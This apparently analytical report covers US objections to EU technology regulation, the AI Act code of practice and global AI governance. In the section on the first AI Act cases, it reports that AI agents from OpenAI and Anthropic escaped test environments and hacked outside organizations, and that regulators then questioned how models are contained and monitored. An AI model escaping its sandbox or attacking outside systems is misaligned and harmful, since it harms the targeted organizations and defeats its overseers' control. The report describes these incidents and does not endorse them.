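The EU's digital rules also apply to Chinese companies, so Trump's claim that such rules let China's largest technology companies off entirely is wrong. ByteDance challenged its designation as a gatekeeper and lost in the EU's General Court in 2024. In May 2025 Ireland's privacy regulator fined ByteDance's subsidiary TikTok €530 million, more than four times the fine on X, partly for sending European users' data to China. The Commission has also opened DSA cases against the Chinese-owned shopping sites AliExpress and Temu, and in February 2026 it opened one against Shein, which was founded in China.

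One comparison supports the American complaint. The Commission closed a case against TikTok without a fine on the same day it fined X, though both cases involved the companies' advertising archives. The Commission said TikTok had promised to correct the problems and X had not. Regulators generally treat companies better when they settle, so the difference is weak evidence of bias, but it understandably annoyed Washington.

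European companies are subject to the DSA and ordinary competition law, though none is a gatekeeper. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, must meet the DSA's strictest duties and lost a court challenge against them in September 2025. In June 2025, the Commission fined the German food delivery company Delivery Hero and its Spanish subsidiary Glovo €329 million for taking part in a cartel.

The discrimination objection is therefore much stronger against the DMA than against EU technology regulation as a whole. In practice, the DMA applies mostly to American companies, and EU lawmakers knew it would. But there is little evidence that they wanted that result because the companies were American.

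### From the joint statement to the Google fine

The EU and the United States tried to contain the dispute in their trade deal. In a joint statement on 21 August 2025, they promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", without naming either platform law. American officials took this as a commitment to change how the EU treated technology companies, but the Commission said its laws were not part of the deal. The Commission could agree to the wording because it does not regard those laws as unjustified barriers, and the statement was not legally binding.

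In September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favoring its own advertising technology, this time under the EU's general competition law. Trump threatened a Section 301 case and wrote that the money would otherwise have gone to American investment and jobs, The Hill reported. In November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested Washington could ease its steel and aluminum tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail, according to ITIF.

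On 16 December 2025, eleven days after the fine on X, USTR accused the EU and its members of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service companies. Besides Spotify, SAP and Mistral, USTR threatened Accenture and Siemens, according to Bloomberg's *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax*, and DHL, Amadeus, Capgemini and Publicis, according to Accounting Today.

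Washington was willing to use European AI developers as leverage in a dispute about other technology. Mistral, which it threatened, competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, while the fines on Google, Apple, Meta and X did not concern competition between AI developers. That made Mistral an odd target for a response to the platform laws, but it is the best-known European AI company, and a threat against it was likely to get attention in Paris.

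Talks followed instead of fees, and in April 2026 Greer said that his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". The Korea Times (2026) reports that he also hoped for results from South Korea and Australia, so the campaign against digital rules extended beyond Europe. On 25 June the EU formally adopted two regulations to carry out its side of the tariff deal (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026), but neither platform law changed.

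The calm lasted less than a month. On 21 July, with a new Google fine expected, 25 members of Congress urged Trump to act against the EU's tech rules and suggested trade investigations (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. It found that Google had favored its own services in search results and prevented app developers from directing customers to offers outside its Play Store.

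In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer described the Commission's recent decisions on Android and search data as forced technology transfer. He said dialogue could take place only during a "ceasefire". In effect, he wanted the Commission to stop enforcing the law against American companies while the two sides discussed it.

Greer also said that the EU's fines on Google amounted to more than 2% of the EU budget, a larger contribution than many member states make. The two most recent fines alone total about €3.8 billion, or roughly 2% of one year's budget. But once fines are final, they reduce what member states pay in rather than giving the Commission more to spend, so revenue is a weak motive for the officials who impose them.

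Trump went further the next day, writing that the EU had fined American companies "for no reason at all" and that Google's fines had reached $18 billion. In *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (2026), Hallam calls the first claim false and notes that Trump gave no evidence or time frame for the second. The Commission's competition and DMA fines on Google since 2017 come to about €10.4 billion (roughly $12 billion), after courts reduced one fine and annulled another of €1.49 billion. Trump's figure may include fines from national authorities. The annulment shows that American companies can win against the Commission in European courts.

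### The investigation Trump announced

In the post announcing a Section 301 investigation, Trump also wrote that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that he expected a substantial tariff. ITIF's *Trump Administration Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), published the same day, welcomed the announcement but described the investigation as planned by the administration rather than already started. Google said it appreciated the government's engagement.

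Responding to the threat, the Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, said the Commission fully embraced the American call for dialogue but would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*). TTNews reports that Geraldine Byrne Nason, Ireland's ambassador in Washington, told Bloomberg Television that Europe did not discriminate.

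No case had followed by mid-November, and there was no sign that the Commission had reversed the fine. The two sides were still talking on 30 November, when Greer joined a meeting of EU trade ministers by video to discuss transatlantic trade, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026).

Washington may have less need for a case over digital rules because it now has another way to press the EU. EUalive reports that USTR could raise the 15% duty it proposed in its factory-capacity case to 20% if it judges current talks and existing commitments "unsatisfactory". If USTR counts the August 2025 promise on digital barriers among those commitments, it could use the higher rate to press for changes to the DMA. That would be risky, because the higher rate would void the trade deal.

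### Did American pressure slow enforcement?

The Commission has continued to fine American technology companies since Trump returned to office.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million | Kept app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million | Made users accept personalized ads or pay a subscription |
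| September 2025 | Google | General competition law | €2.95 billion | Favored its own advertising technology |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million | Misleading check marks, poor ad archive, obstruction of researchers |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million | Favored its own services and restricted app developers |

However, trade concerns appear to have delayed the September 2025 fine by a few days. The Hill reports that the EU held off on it earlier in the week it was issued. Press accounts at the time said that Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, feared the fine would disrupt promised cuts in American tariffs on cars.

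The Google case under the DMA moved much more slowly. The Commission opened its first DMA investigations, into Apple, Meta and Google, in March 2024. The law sets a 12-month target for decisions. Apple and Meta received theirs after 13 months, but Google waited 28. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, though Google also kept offering changes to its search results, and regulators have reason to be careful with a decision they will have to defend in court.

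The Commission has also kept its penalties low. Each of the three DMA fines was below 0.3% of the company's worldwide revenue, though the law allows up to 10%. When Meta agreed in December 2025 to give European users a new choice about personalized advertising, the Commission did not impose the daily penalties it had threatened. Low fines are common in the first years of a new law, so caution towards Washington is only one possible explanation.

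American threats have probably affected when the Commission acts and how much it demands, but they have not stopped it from enforcing either law. They may also have made it harder for the EU to offer formal concessions. Ribera has said that the DMA is not a bargaining chip and that the EU treats the subject as a matter of sovereignty.

The wider US-EU relationship also affects what European politicians will accept. In *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) argues that the turning point for European officials was Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, which had nothing to do with technology. Scott, who ran workshops on transatlantic digital policy, also finds that the two sides have been moving closer on AI governance and children's online safety. He argues that they find it harder to cooperate mainly because they no longer trust each other.

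## What do US officials and companies object to in the EU AI Act?

American officials have fought the EU's AI Act more quietly than its platform laws. They made their most detailed objections in a diplomatic letter, and they seem never to have threatened tariffs over the Act alone. The dispute is still better evidence about resistance to global AI rules than the disputes over taxes and app stores, because the Act covers how companies document, test and secure AI models.

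### What Vance, the US mission and Kratsios said

The Act's first provisions, which ban uses such as social scoring, took effect on 2 February 2025. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance warned an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies. He cited reports that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said America "cannot and will not accept that".

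Vance criticized two European laws by name: the DSA and the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He said the GDPR burdened smaller firms with endless legal costs. He did not name the AI Act. In his speech, he objected both to any government regulating AI too early and to foreign governments regulating American companies. Only the first objection would clearly apply to a rule that the United States had helped to write.

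In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to complain that several elements of the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI "are not found in the AI Act" (Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*). The code is a voluntary document that explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Thirteen experts drafted it for the Commission, and about 1,000 interested parties commented.

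The US mission wanted the drafters of the EU's code of practice to make it more flexible and less prescriptive, align it with the Act, protect trade secrets better and clarify how it related to EU copyright law, according to Bertuzzi's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (2025). A person familiar with the letter told Bloomberg that the mission also asked for the introduction of the whole Act to be suspended unless the EU addressed these concerns, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025).

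Many of these points came from industry. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli report in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that in February Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft "unworkable and infeasible". He also said Meta would make sure the administration understood the company's experience. Alphabet had objected to the provisions on copyright and outside testing.

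Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said on 30 July 2025 that leading American companies were being forced to sign the code to get access to the European market, which he called "unfortunate" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). In January 2026 he told NBC News that regulations like the AI Act were "an absolute disaster" (Perlo, *White House tech chief slams EU AI Act*). He has told Fox News that he recommends rules for particular sectors instead, tailored to each country's priorities.

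Companies did not have to sign the code, contrary to what Kratsios said. Meta refused and still offers its AI in Europe. But companies were under some pressure to sign. The Act's duties bind every provider, so a company that rejects the code must show by other means that it complies. Before the code was finished, the Commission also warned that companies that didn't sign could face more difficulty.

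### Cost, vagueness, reach and China

The simplest complaint is about cost. Heiber, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected that the draft code required extensive publication and testing by the AI Office and "undefined third parties". The Chamber also disliked the code's lighter requirements for small firms. Vance, by contrast, had worried that regulation favors large companies over small ones, so the American critics disagreed about which firms bore too much of the burden.

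Some companies feared delay more than expense. They worried that if outside experts had to assess a model before its release, the assessment could in effect become a license. The drafters responded in the second draft that the assessment would not amount to "de facto preapproval", according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

Companies also complain that the rules are vague. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the mission's request for flexibility, because a less prescriptive code leaves companies less certain about what will satisfy the Commission.

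Copyright is the clearest example of the objection to the Act's reach. EU law lets copyright holders forbid commercial text and data mining of their work, which can include AI training. An explanatory passage in the Act states that providers should respect such refusals wherever they train their models. American law has no equivalent opt-out, and in June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training on copyrighted books could be fair use, which requires no permission. A San Francisco developer that wants to sell in Europe may therefore have to leave out material it could lawfully use at home.

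However, some of the Act's influence abroad is voluntary. Research described in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) found that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it.

American officials also link European regulation to the rivalry with China. In March 2026 Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, told CNBC that Europe needed American data centers and AI hardware, and would not be part of the AI economy if it regulated their suppliers "off the continent" (TechSpot). In June he urged Europe to side with the United States in an "AI war" with China (The News, *EU should side with Washington in 'AI war' with China*, 2026). The Chamber worried more narrowly that transparency rules could expose trade secrets to Chinese competitors.

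The Act applies equally to Chinese developers that offer models in the EU. It could still help China indirectly, because American companies do much more business in Europe than Chinese ones and complying might slow their research. There is little evidence, however, that compliance slows research.

### How American companies divided over the code

The Commission received the final code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Within weeks, the main American developers had announced different decisions about signing the code.

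| Company | Decision | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Refused | The code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | It supported AI safety, but other parts harmed innovation and the copyright terms were overreach |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signing showed its commitment to Europe, which had focused too often on regulation |
| Anthropic | Signed | The code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported |
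| Google | Signed | The Act and code still risked slowing AI in Europe, through copyright terms, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets |
| Microsoft | Signed | Its president, Brad Smith, had said that it wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry |

Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Most of the six companies had objections, but only Meta rejected it completely.

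The companies' businesses explain part of the split. OpenAI and Anthropic depended on selling access to their models, and both had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed. They already did much of what the safety chapter required. CSIS reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that outside assessment should be mandatory, while several industry representatives called it unfeasible. Meta earned its money from advertising and let anyone download its leading models, which made their use harder to monitor after release.

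Companies may have signed the code without approving of it. Google's statement contained nearly as much criticism as support, and every signatory had a practical reason to prefer an agreed way to comply over a dispute with the AI Office. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, from the Disruptive Competition Project of the technology lobby group CCIA, warned that an overreaching code would put signatories at a disadvantage.

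xAI's choice is more informative, because the company could have signed everything or nothing. It accepted the rules on assessing severe risks and rejected those on copyright and documentation. Google's complaints were also mostly about matters other than safety testing. This suggests that the companies' objections to the code depended heavily on its copyright and disclosure terms, which a limit on computing power would not need to include.

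The companies were also less hostile than their government. In May 2025, an AI Office official said American companies had not changed their attitude to the code since Trump took office (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken further steps to comply with the Act. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data and that Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text. Even Meta promised to work with the AI Office on a practical approach to transparency.

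### ITIF's case on cost

ITIF, the think tank that wants a trade case over the DMA, argues that the AI Act also burdens American companies disproportionately. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath 2026) bases this argument on market shares and maximum fines, and does not estimate compliance costs in dollars.

American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%, according to the web analytics company StatCounter. StatCounter counts visits that chatbots send to other websites, so it misses people who never click on a link and companies that run downloaded Chinese models themselves. But American models also lead in a German comparison that Nagrath cites. More than 76% of companies using AI there rely on American models, 2% on China's DeepSeek and 1% on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

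Nagrath also cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted notable models worldwide and recorded 40 American and three European ones in 2024. For AI in health care, Nagrath uses a market research report in which 65% of 20 key companies had American headquarters. Neither figure measures sales in Europe. The high-risk rules that would cover many of these health care companies' products do not apply yet.

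The research group Epoch AI estimates that 12 developers have probably trained models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Seven are American and one is European. The count is approximate because developers often keep secret how much computing power they used, so Epoch has to estimate it for many models. The count supports Nagrath's claim that American companies are the largest group, but it also suggests that the threshold is less one-sided than the DMA's, since five of the 12 developers are not American, compared with one of the seven gatekeepers.

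The argument about fines is weaker. Nagrath gives a maximum of 7% of worldwide turnover, but that rate applies to banned uses of AI. The maximum for general-purpose models is 3%. For Microsoft, whose revenue was $281.7 billion in fiscal 2025, a 7% fine would be $19.7 billion and a 3% fine would be $8.5 billion.

Nagrath adds that AI brought in less than 5% of Microsoft's revenue, so a fine could be large relative to its AI business. That share is based on AI revenue of $13 billion a year as of January 2025, when the business was growing very quickly. The argument also does not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell little besides AI. Companies that comply do not pay fines, so the maximum fine is not a compliance cost.

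Earlier estimates of the Act's cost met similar criticism. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The estimate relied on a study for the Commission that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had helped prepare. CEPS researchers replied that the Center had misinterpreted their figures. The extra cost of up to 17% in their study applied only to high-risk systems, and only if a company was doing none of the required work already.

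The Future Society, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, estimated in 2023 that compliance for general-purpose models would cost around 1% of the investment in a large model. It made the estimate before lawmakers settled the final text, and developers do not seem to have published figures from their own accounts. If 1% is roughly right, the direct cost is too small to change whether the United States or China leads in AI.

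Delayed launches could matter more, but so far they have mainly affected European customers. After a dispute over privacy law, for example, Meta held its AI assistant back from the EU for about nine months, until March 2025, but continued to develop it in the United States.

### Who wanted the Act delayed?

The Commission did not grant the pause Washington requested. It said it would not back down on the Code of Practice, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. In July 2025 it ruled out delaying the Act, as King & Spalding's *No Stop the Clock for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule.

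Four months later, the Commission partly reversed itself. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that included delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses. The European Parliament had voted for a delay by late April 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and the delay became law before the rules were due to apply that August. The later deadlines help American suppliers of software for hiring, credit scoring or policing, as well as their European competitors and customers.

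European companies and politicians had demanded such a delay for months. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already asked for one. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, proposed suspending the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. France and Germany backed a 12-month delay the day before the Commission published its proposal.

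A delay also made practical sense because the technical standards that companies needed to prove compliance were late, and manufacturers cannot easily certify products without them.

American pressure may have contributed to the proposal. Shortly beforehand, the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act and other digital rules. The Commission also wanted to protect the trade deal it had reached that summer.

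But the omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, not the rules for general-purpose models, which the US mission had concentrated on. The high-risk rules affect European banks, employers and manufacturers at least as much as American AI labs, so European pressure explains the delay better than American pressure does. The Commission would probably have proposed something similar without the American letter.

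European resistance to the Act, including the claim that regulation holds back AI, also began before Trump returned to office. In November 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the Act, the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for the models behind chatbots, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

American companies probably had more influence on the code than on the Act's timetable. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, describes a report in which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accused large technology companies of weakening the code. Haeck reports CCIA's reply that model providers made up only 5% of the groups involved. That is a weak defense, because the number of participants does not show how much influence each had. The code could only succeed if the leading developers signed it, which gave them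 more leverage than a charity or a publisher.

In March 2025 the drafters removed "large-scale discrimination" from the risks that companies had to manage, against the wishes of some members of the European Parliament. The US mission sent its letter in April, so the letter cannot have caused that change. However, Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers were already worried about pressure from the administration and companies.

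After the final version of the code of practice appeared, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to follow the code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

### The first cases against American developers

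Days before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for its AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The office said it preferred to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and would use its formal powers if these failed (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*).

The Commission used those powers within weeks. By early September it had asked selected developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

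OpenAI and Anthropic came under particular scrutiny because AI agents from both companies had escaped test environments that summer and hacked outside organizations. The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

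By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open that month or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organizations based in the EU.

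The legal basis for a case is uncertain. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address.

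The Commission's interpretation would strengthen the American objection that the Act reaches too far, because the Act would cover companies' internal research as well as the models they sell in Europe. But a regulator that ignored testing would miss accidents that can harm people outside the company before a model is sold. A global agreement that limited AI training would face the same objection, since it would also have to govern work inside the laboratory.

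The US administration appears not to have responded publicly to the reported plans by 6 December. It had responded to the July fine on Google on the day of the fine, and that complaint was mainly about the DMA. The administration had less to object to this time because the Commission had not yet opened a case against either AI company.

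## What has Washington said about AI rules that would bind every country?

Since July 2025 American officials have also rejected most proposals by others for international AI rules. Some of their reasons are the ones they give in Brussels, chiefly that regulation slows innovation. Others are new, such as distrust of the United Nations and fear that China would shape the rules. But over the same period Trump has offered to help enforce the international ban on biological weapons and has discussed AI "guardrails" with China's president, Xi Jinping.

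### The AI Action Plan and the Security Council

The White House published its AI Action Plan, the administration's main strategy for the technology, in July 2025. Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the plan supports cooperation among "likeminded nations". But the administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", as quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. It also said that Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance had influenced some of these efforts.

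The complaint about burdensome regulation is the same innovation objection Washington makes to the AI Act. The complaint about cultural agendas resembles its speech objection to the Digital Services Act. The complaint about China is new. In disputes with the EU, Americans argue that regulation helps China catch up, whereas in the Action Plan they worried that China would help write the rules. Three days after the plan appeared, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai.

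The administration planned to use American influence within international bodies to promote looser rules and oppose China's. In the same plan, it urged allies to copy American export controls on sensitive technology and suggested tariffs as one way to press allies that undercut those controls. The administration therefore did not object in principle to international restrictions on technology, at least when it designed them and they mostly burdened China.

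Washington's language became much stronger two months later. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He said that fixating on social equity, climate and "so-called existential risk" endangered progress, and that national independence and sovereignty offered a better path.

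The jurisdiction objection to EU law is that officials in Brussels make decisions for American companies without answering to American voters. An international agreement could partly meet that objection by giving Washington a say. Kratsios's objection to centralized control goes further, because it would still apply if the agreement created a body with authority over AI everywhere.

Washington has also opposed UN work that carries no power to bind countries. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of a 40-person scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can publish assessments but cannot regulate anyone, so the cost of complying with rules doesn't explain the US vote, which probably reflects distrust of the UN.

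### Kratsios's argument for local rules

Kratsios gave his fullest explanation later that month at an AI summit in New Delhi, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI rules should serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He told governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

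Part of the speech repeated the case against EU law. Kratsios said a focus on safety and "speculative risks" held back competition and entrenched established companies, as Vance had said in Paris a year earlier. But he also made arguments that American officials seldom use in Brussels. He warned that centralizing control of AI in the name of safety made its use for tyranny more likely. He said rules based on fear could leave AI undeveloped, as had happened with nuclear power for decades, and would shut poorer countries out of the AI economy.

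He did say that regulation to protect the public was necessary to earn its trust, and he repeated his preference for separate rules for each sector.

Kratsios was also in New Delhi to sell American technology. He promoted a government program to export American AI, announced new financing for buyers in developing countries, and said that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. He advised countries to pursue "AI sovereignty" by quickly adopting the best available technology, which he had just described as American. That advice suited American companies. His warning about central control could still be sincere, but Washington also has a commercial reason to oppose global rules, which has little to do with liberty.

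The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. It later joined more than 80 countries in endorsing the New Delhi summit's declaration, whose commitments were voluntary.

### Helberg and "real-world harms"

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was more open to cooperation when he spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in June 2026. He said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", Nextgov reports, but that officials were discussing the potential benefits of working with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided what to do.

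Helberg objected to institutions with authority over member states. When he criticized the EU in Brussels that April, he had argued instead that its rules were driving American companies away and leaving Europe behind in technology.

Helberg's distinction between global standards and real-world harms leaves some room for agreements on AI safety. An agreement to share information about AI-assisted cyberattacks would clearly fit. A compute cap is meant mainly to prevent dangers that have not yet occurred, so he might consider it speculative. But what counts as speculative can change, and the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which came to light within months of his remarks, made loss of control over AI harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

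### What the Carolina Principles commit governments to

In September 2026 the United States used its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, Russia and the EU, to promote its approach. Before a ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Canada signaled it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

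On 2 September the ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles, a set of non-binding guidelines. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that every G20 country had backed them, including China and Russia, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). G20 leaders were due to consider the guidelines at a summit in Florida in December.

The Star and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) both describe the agreement as favoring existing regulators over new ones for AI. The text is milder than that. G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains no commitment to avoid new regulators and does not even mention AI by name. On regulation, its main points are these:

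- Governments should apply existing rules for particular sectors "where appropriate".
- They should focus new regulation on matters that existing law "cannot adequately address".
- They should consider the cost of delaying or giving up a technology when they evaluate rules.
- They should develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while still allowing for international discussions.
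- Cooperation between countries should be voluntary.

A government that wanted to license the most powerful AI models could argue that no existing law adequately addresses them. The Principles would not rule out such licensing, but they offer no support for making it international.

The advice about the harm from delay is the familiar objection that regulation slows innovation. Kratsios also argued that governments should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", as quoted by TechRepublic. This is an argument against laws and institutions designed specially for AI, whether national or international. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters at the meeting that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm", not "theoretical and hypothetical" harm. A compute cap would be hard to justify by that standard, because it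 is meant to prevent harm that has not yet happened.

The sovereignty clause is awkward for Washington because it says countries should develop their own policies, which lets the EU cite the Principles in defense of the AI Act. That may help explain why the EU could accept them. The ministers' longer G20 statement also includes language that Europeans tend to favor, such as support for "risk-based approaches" and "human-centric" innovation. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, still called for governments to prepare together for new dangers such as attacks by rogue AI models.

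China may have supported the Principles without sharing the American view of regulation. TechRepublic attributes its support to tactical pragmatism, since both countries benefit from weak outside limits on their own AI companies. The Principles also committed China to very little. The agreement therefore shows that Washington can win broad support for voluntary language on national control, but it is weaker evidence of how other countries would respond to a serious proposal for binding limits.

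### Did Trump oppose "robust" or "globalist" regulation?

Trump himself rejected international regulation of AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, calling such efforts a "globalist scheme", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). He also announced that the US would call the technology "super intelligence", often shortened to SI. He likened warnings about AI safety to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Both arguments express a general suspicion of international institutions and the experts who advise them, and neither has been prominent in the American case against the AI Act.

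He returned to the subject on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, at a meeting of leaders from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that works by consensus and voluntary commitments. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that had to be managed very carefully. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" and would not allow it, according to White House pool reports quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

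Other news organizations reported a different adjective. The Turkish state agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. So does Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), a Russian report that cites CBS News.

Opposition to "robust" regulation would cover strict American laws as well as international ones, so it would rule out a compute cap no matter who imposed it. Opposition to "globalist" regulation would still allow national rules and perhaps a deal between two governments. "Globalist" is somewhat more likely, since Trump had used the word about AI at the UN two months earlier and a reporter could easily confuse the two words in a live speech. On either reading, opposing "anything to control and stifle SI" is broad, because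 it is the innovation objection and applies no matter who writes the rule.

### An AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons

The best evidence that Trump does not reject every international limit is his UN speech of 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council. Trump said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

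The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States and more than 180 other countries belong to it. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it has no inspectorate, so members have no routine way to check whether others comply. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because it feared inspections would expose the trade secrets of American biotechnology companies.

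Trump did not explain how the AI system would work. To be useful, it would need data from laboratories or other sources in many countries, and members would have to agree on who would run it and what would happen when it flagged a violation. That would probably require a permanent organization, which is hard to reconcile with the speech Kratsios gave the next day.

However, the proposal would use AI to check compliance with a treaty that limits biological weapons, not AI. The United States gave up such weapons in 1969, so better enforcement would restrict it much less than a limit on AI would. The proposal shows that Trump can support international verification, even with a role for the UN, when it serves an American security interest, but it gives little indication of whether he would let others verify what happens in American AI laboratories.

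### Trump's talks with Xi

The talks between Trump and Xi are more relevant because they are about AI itself. The two discussed guardrails when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considers the promise of the newly announced dialogue channels uncertain. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai is more positive and credits the visit with moving AI issues into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

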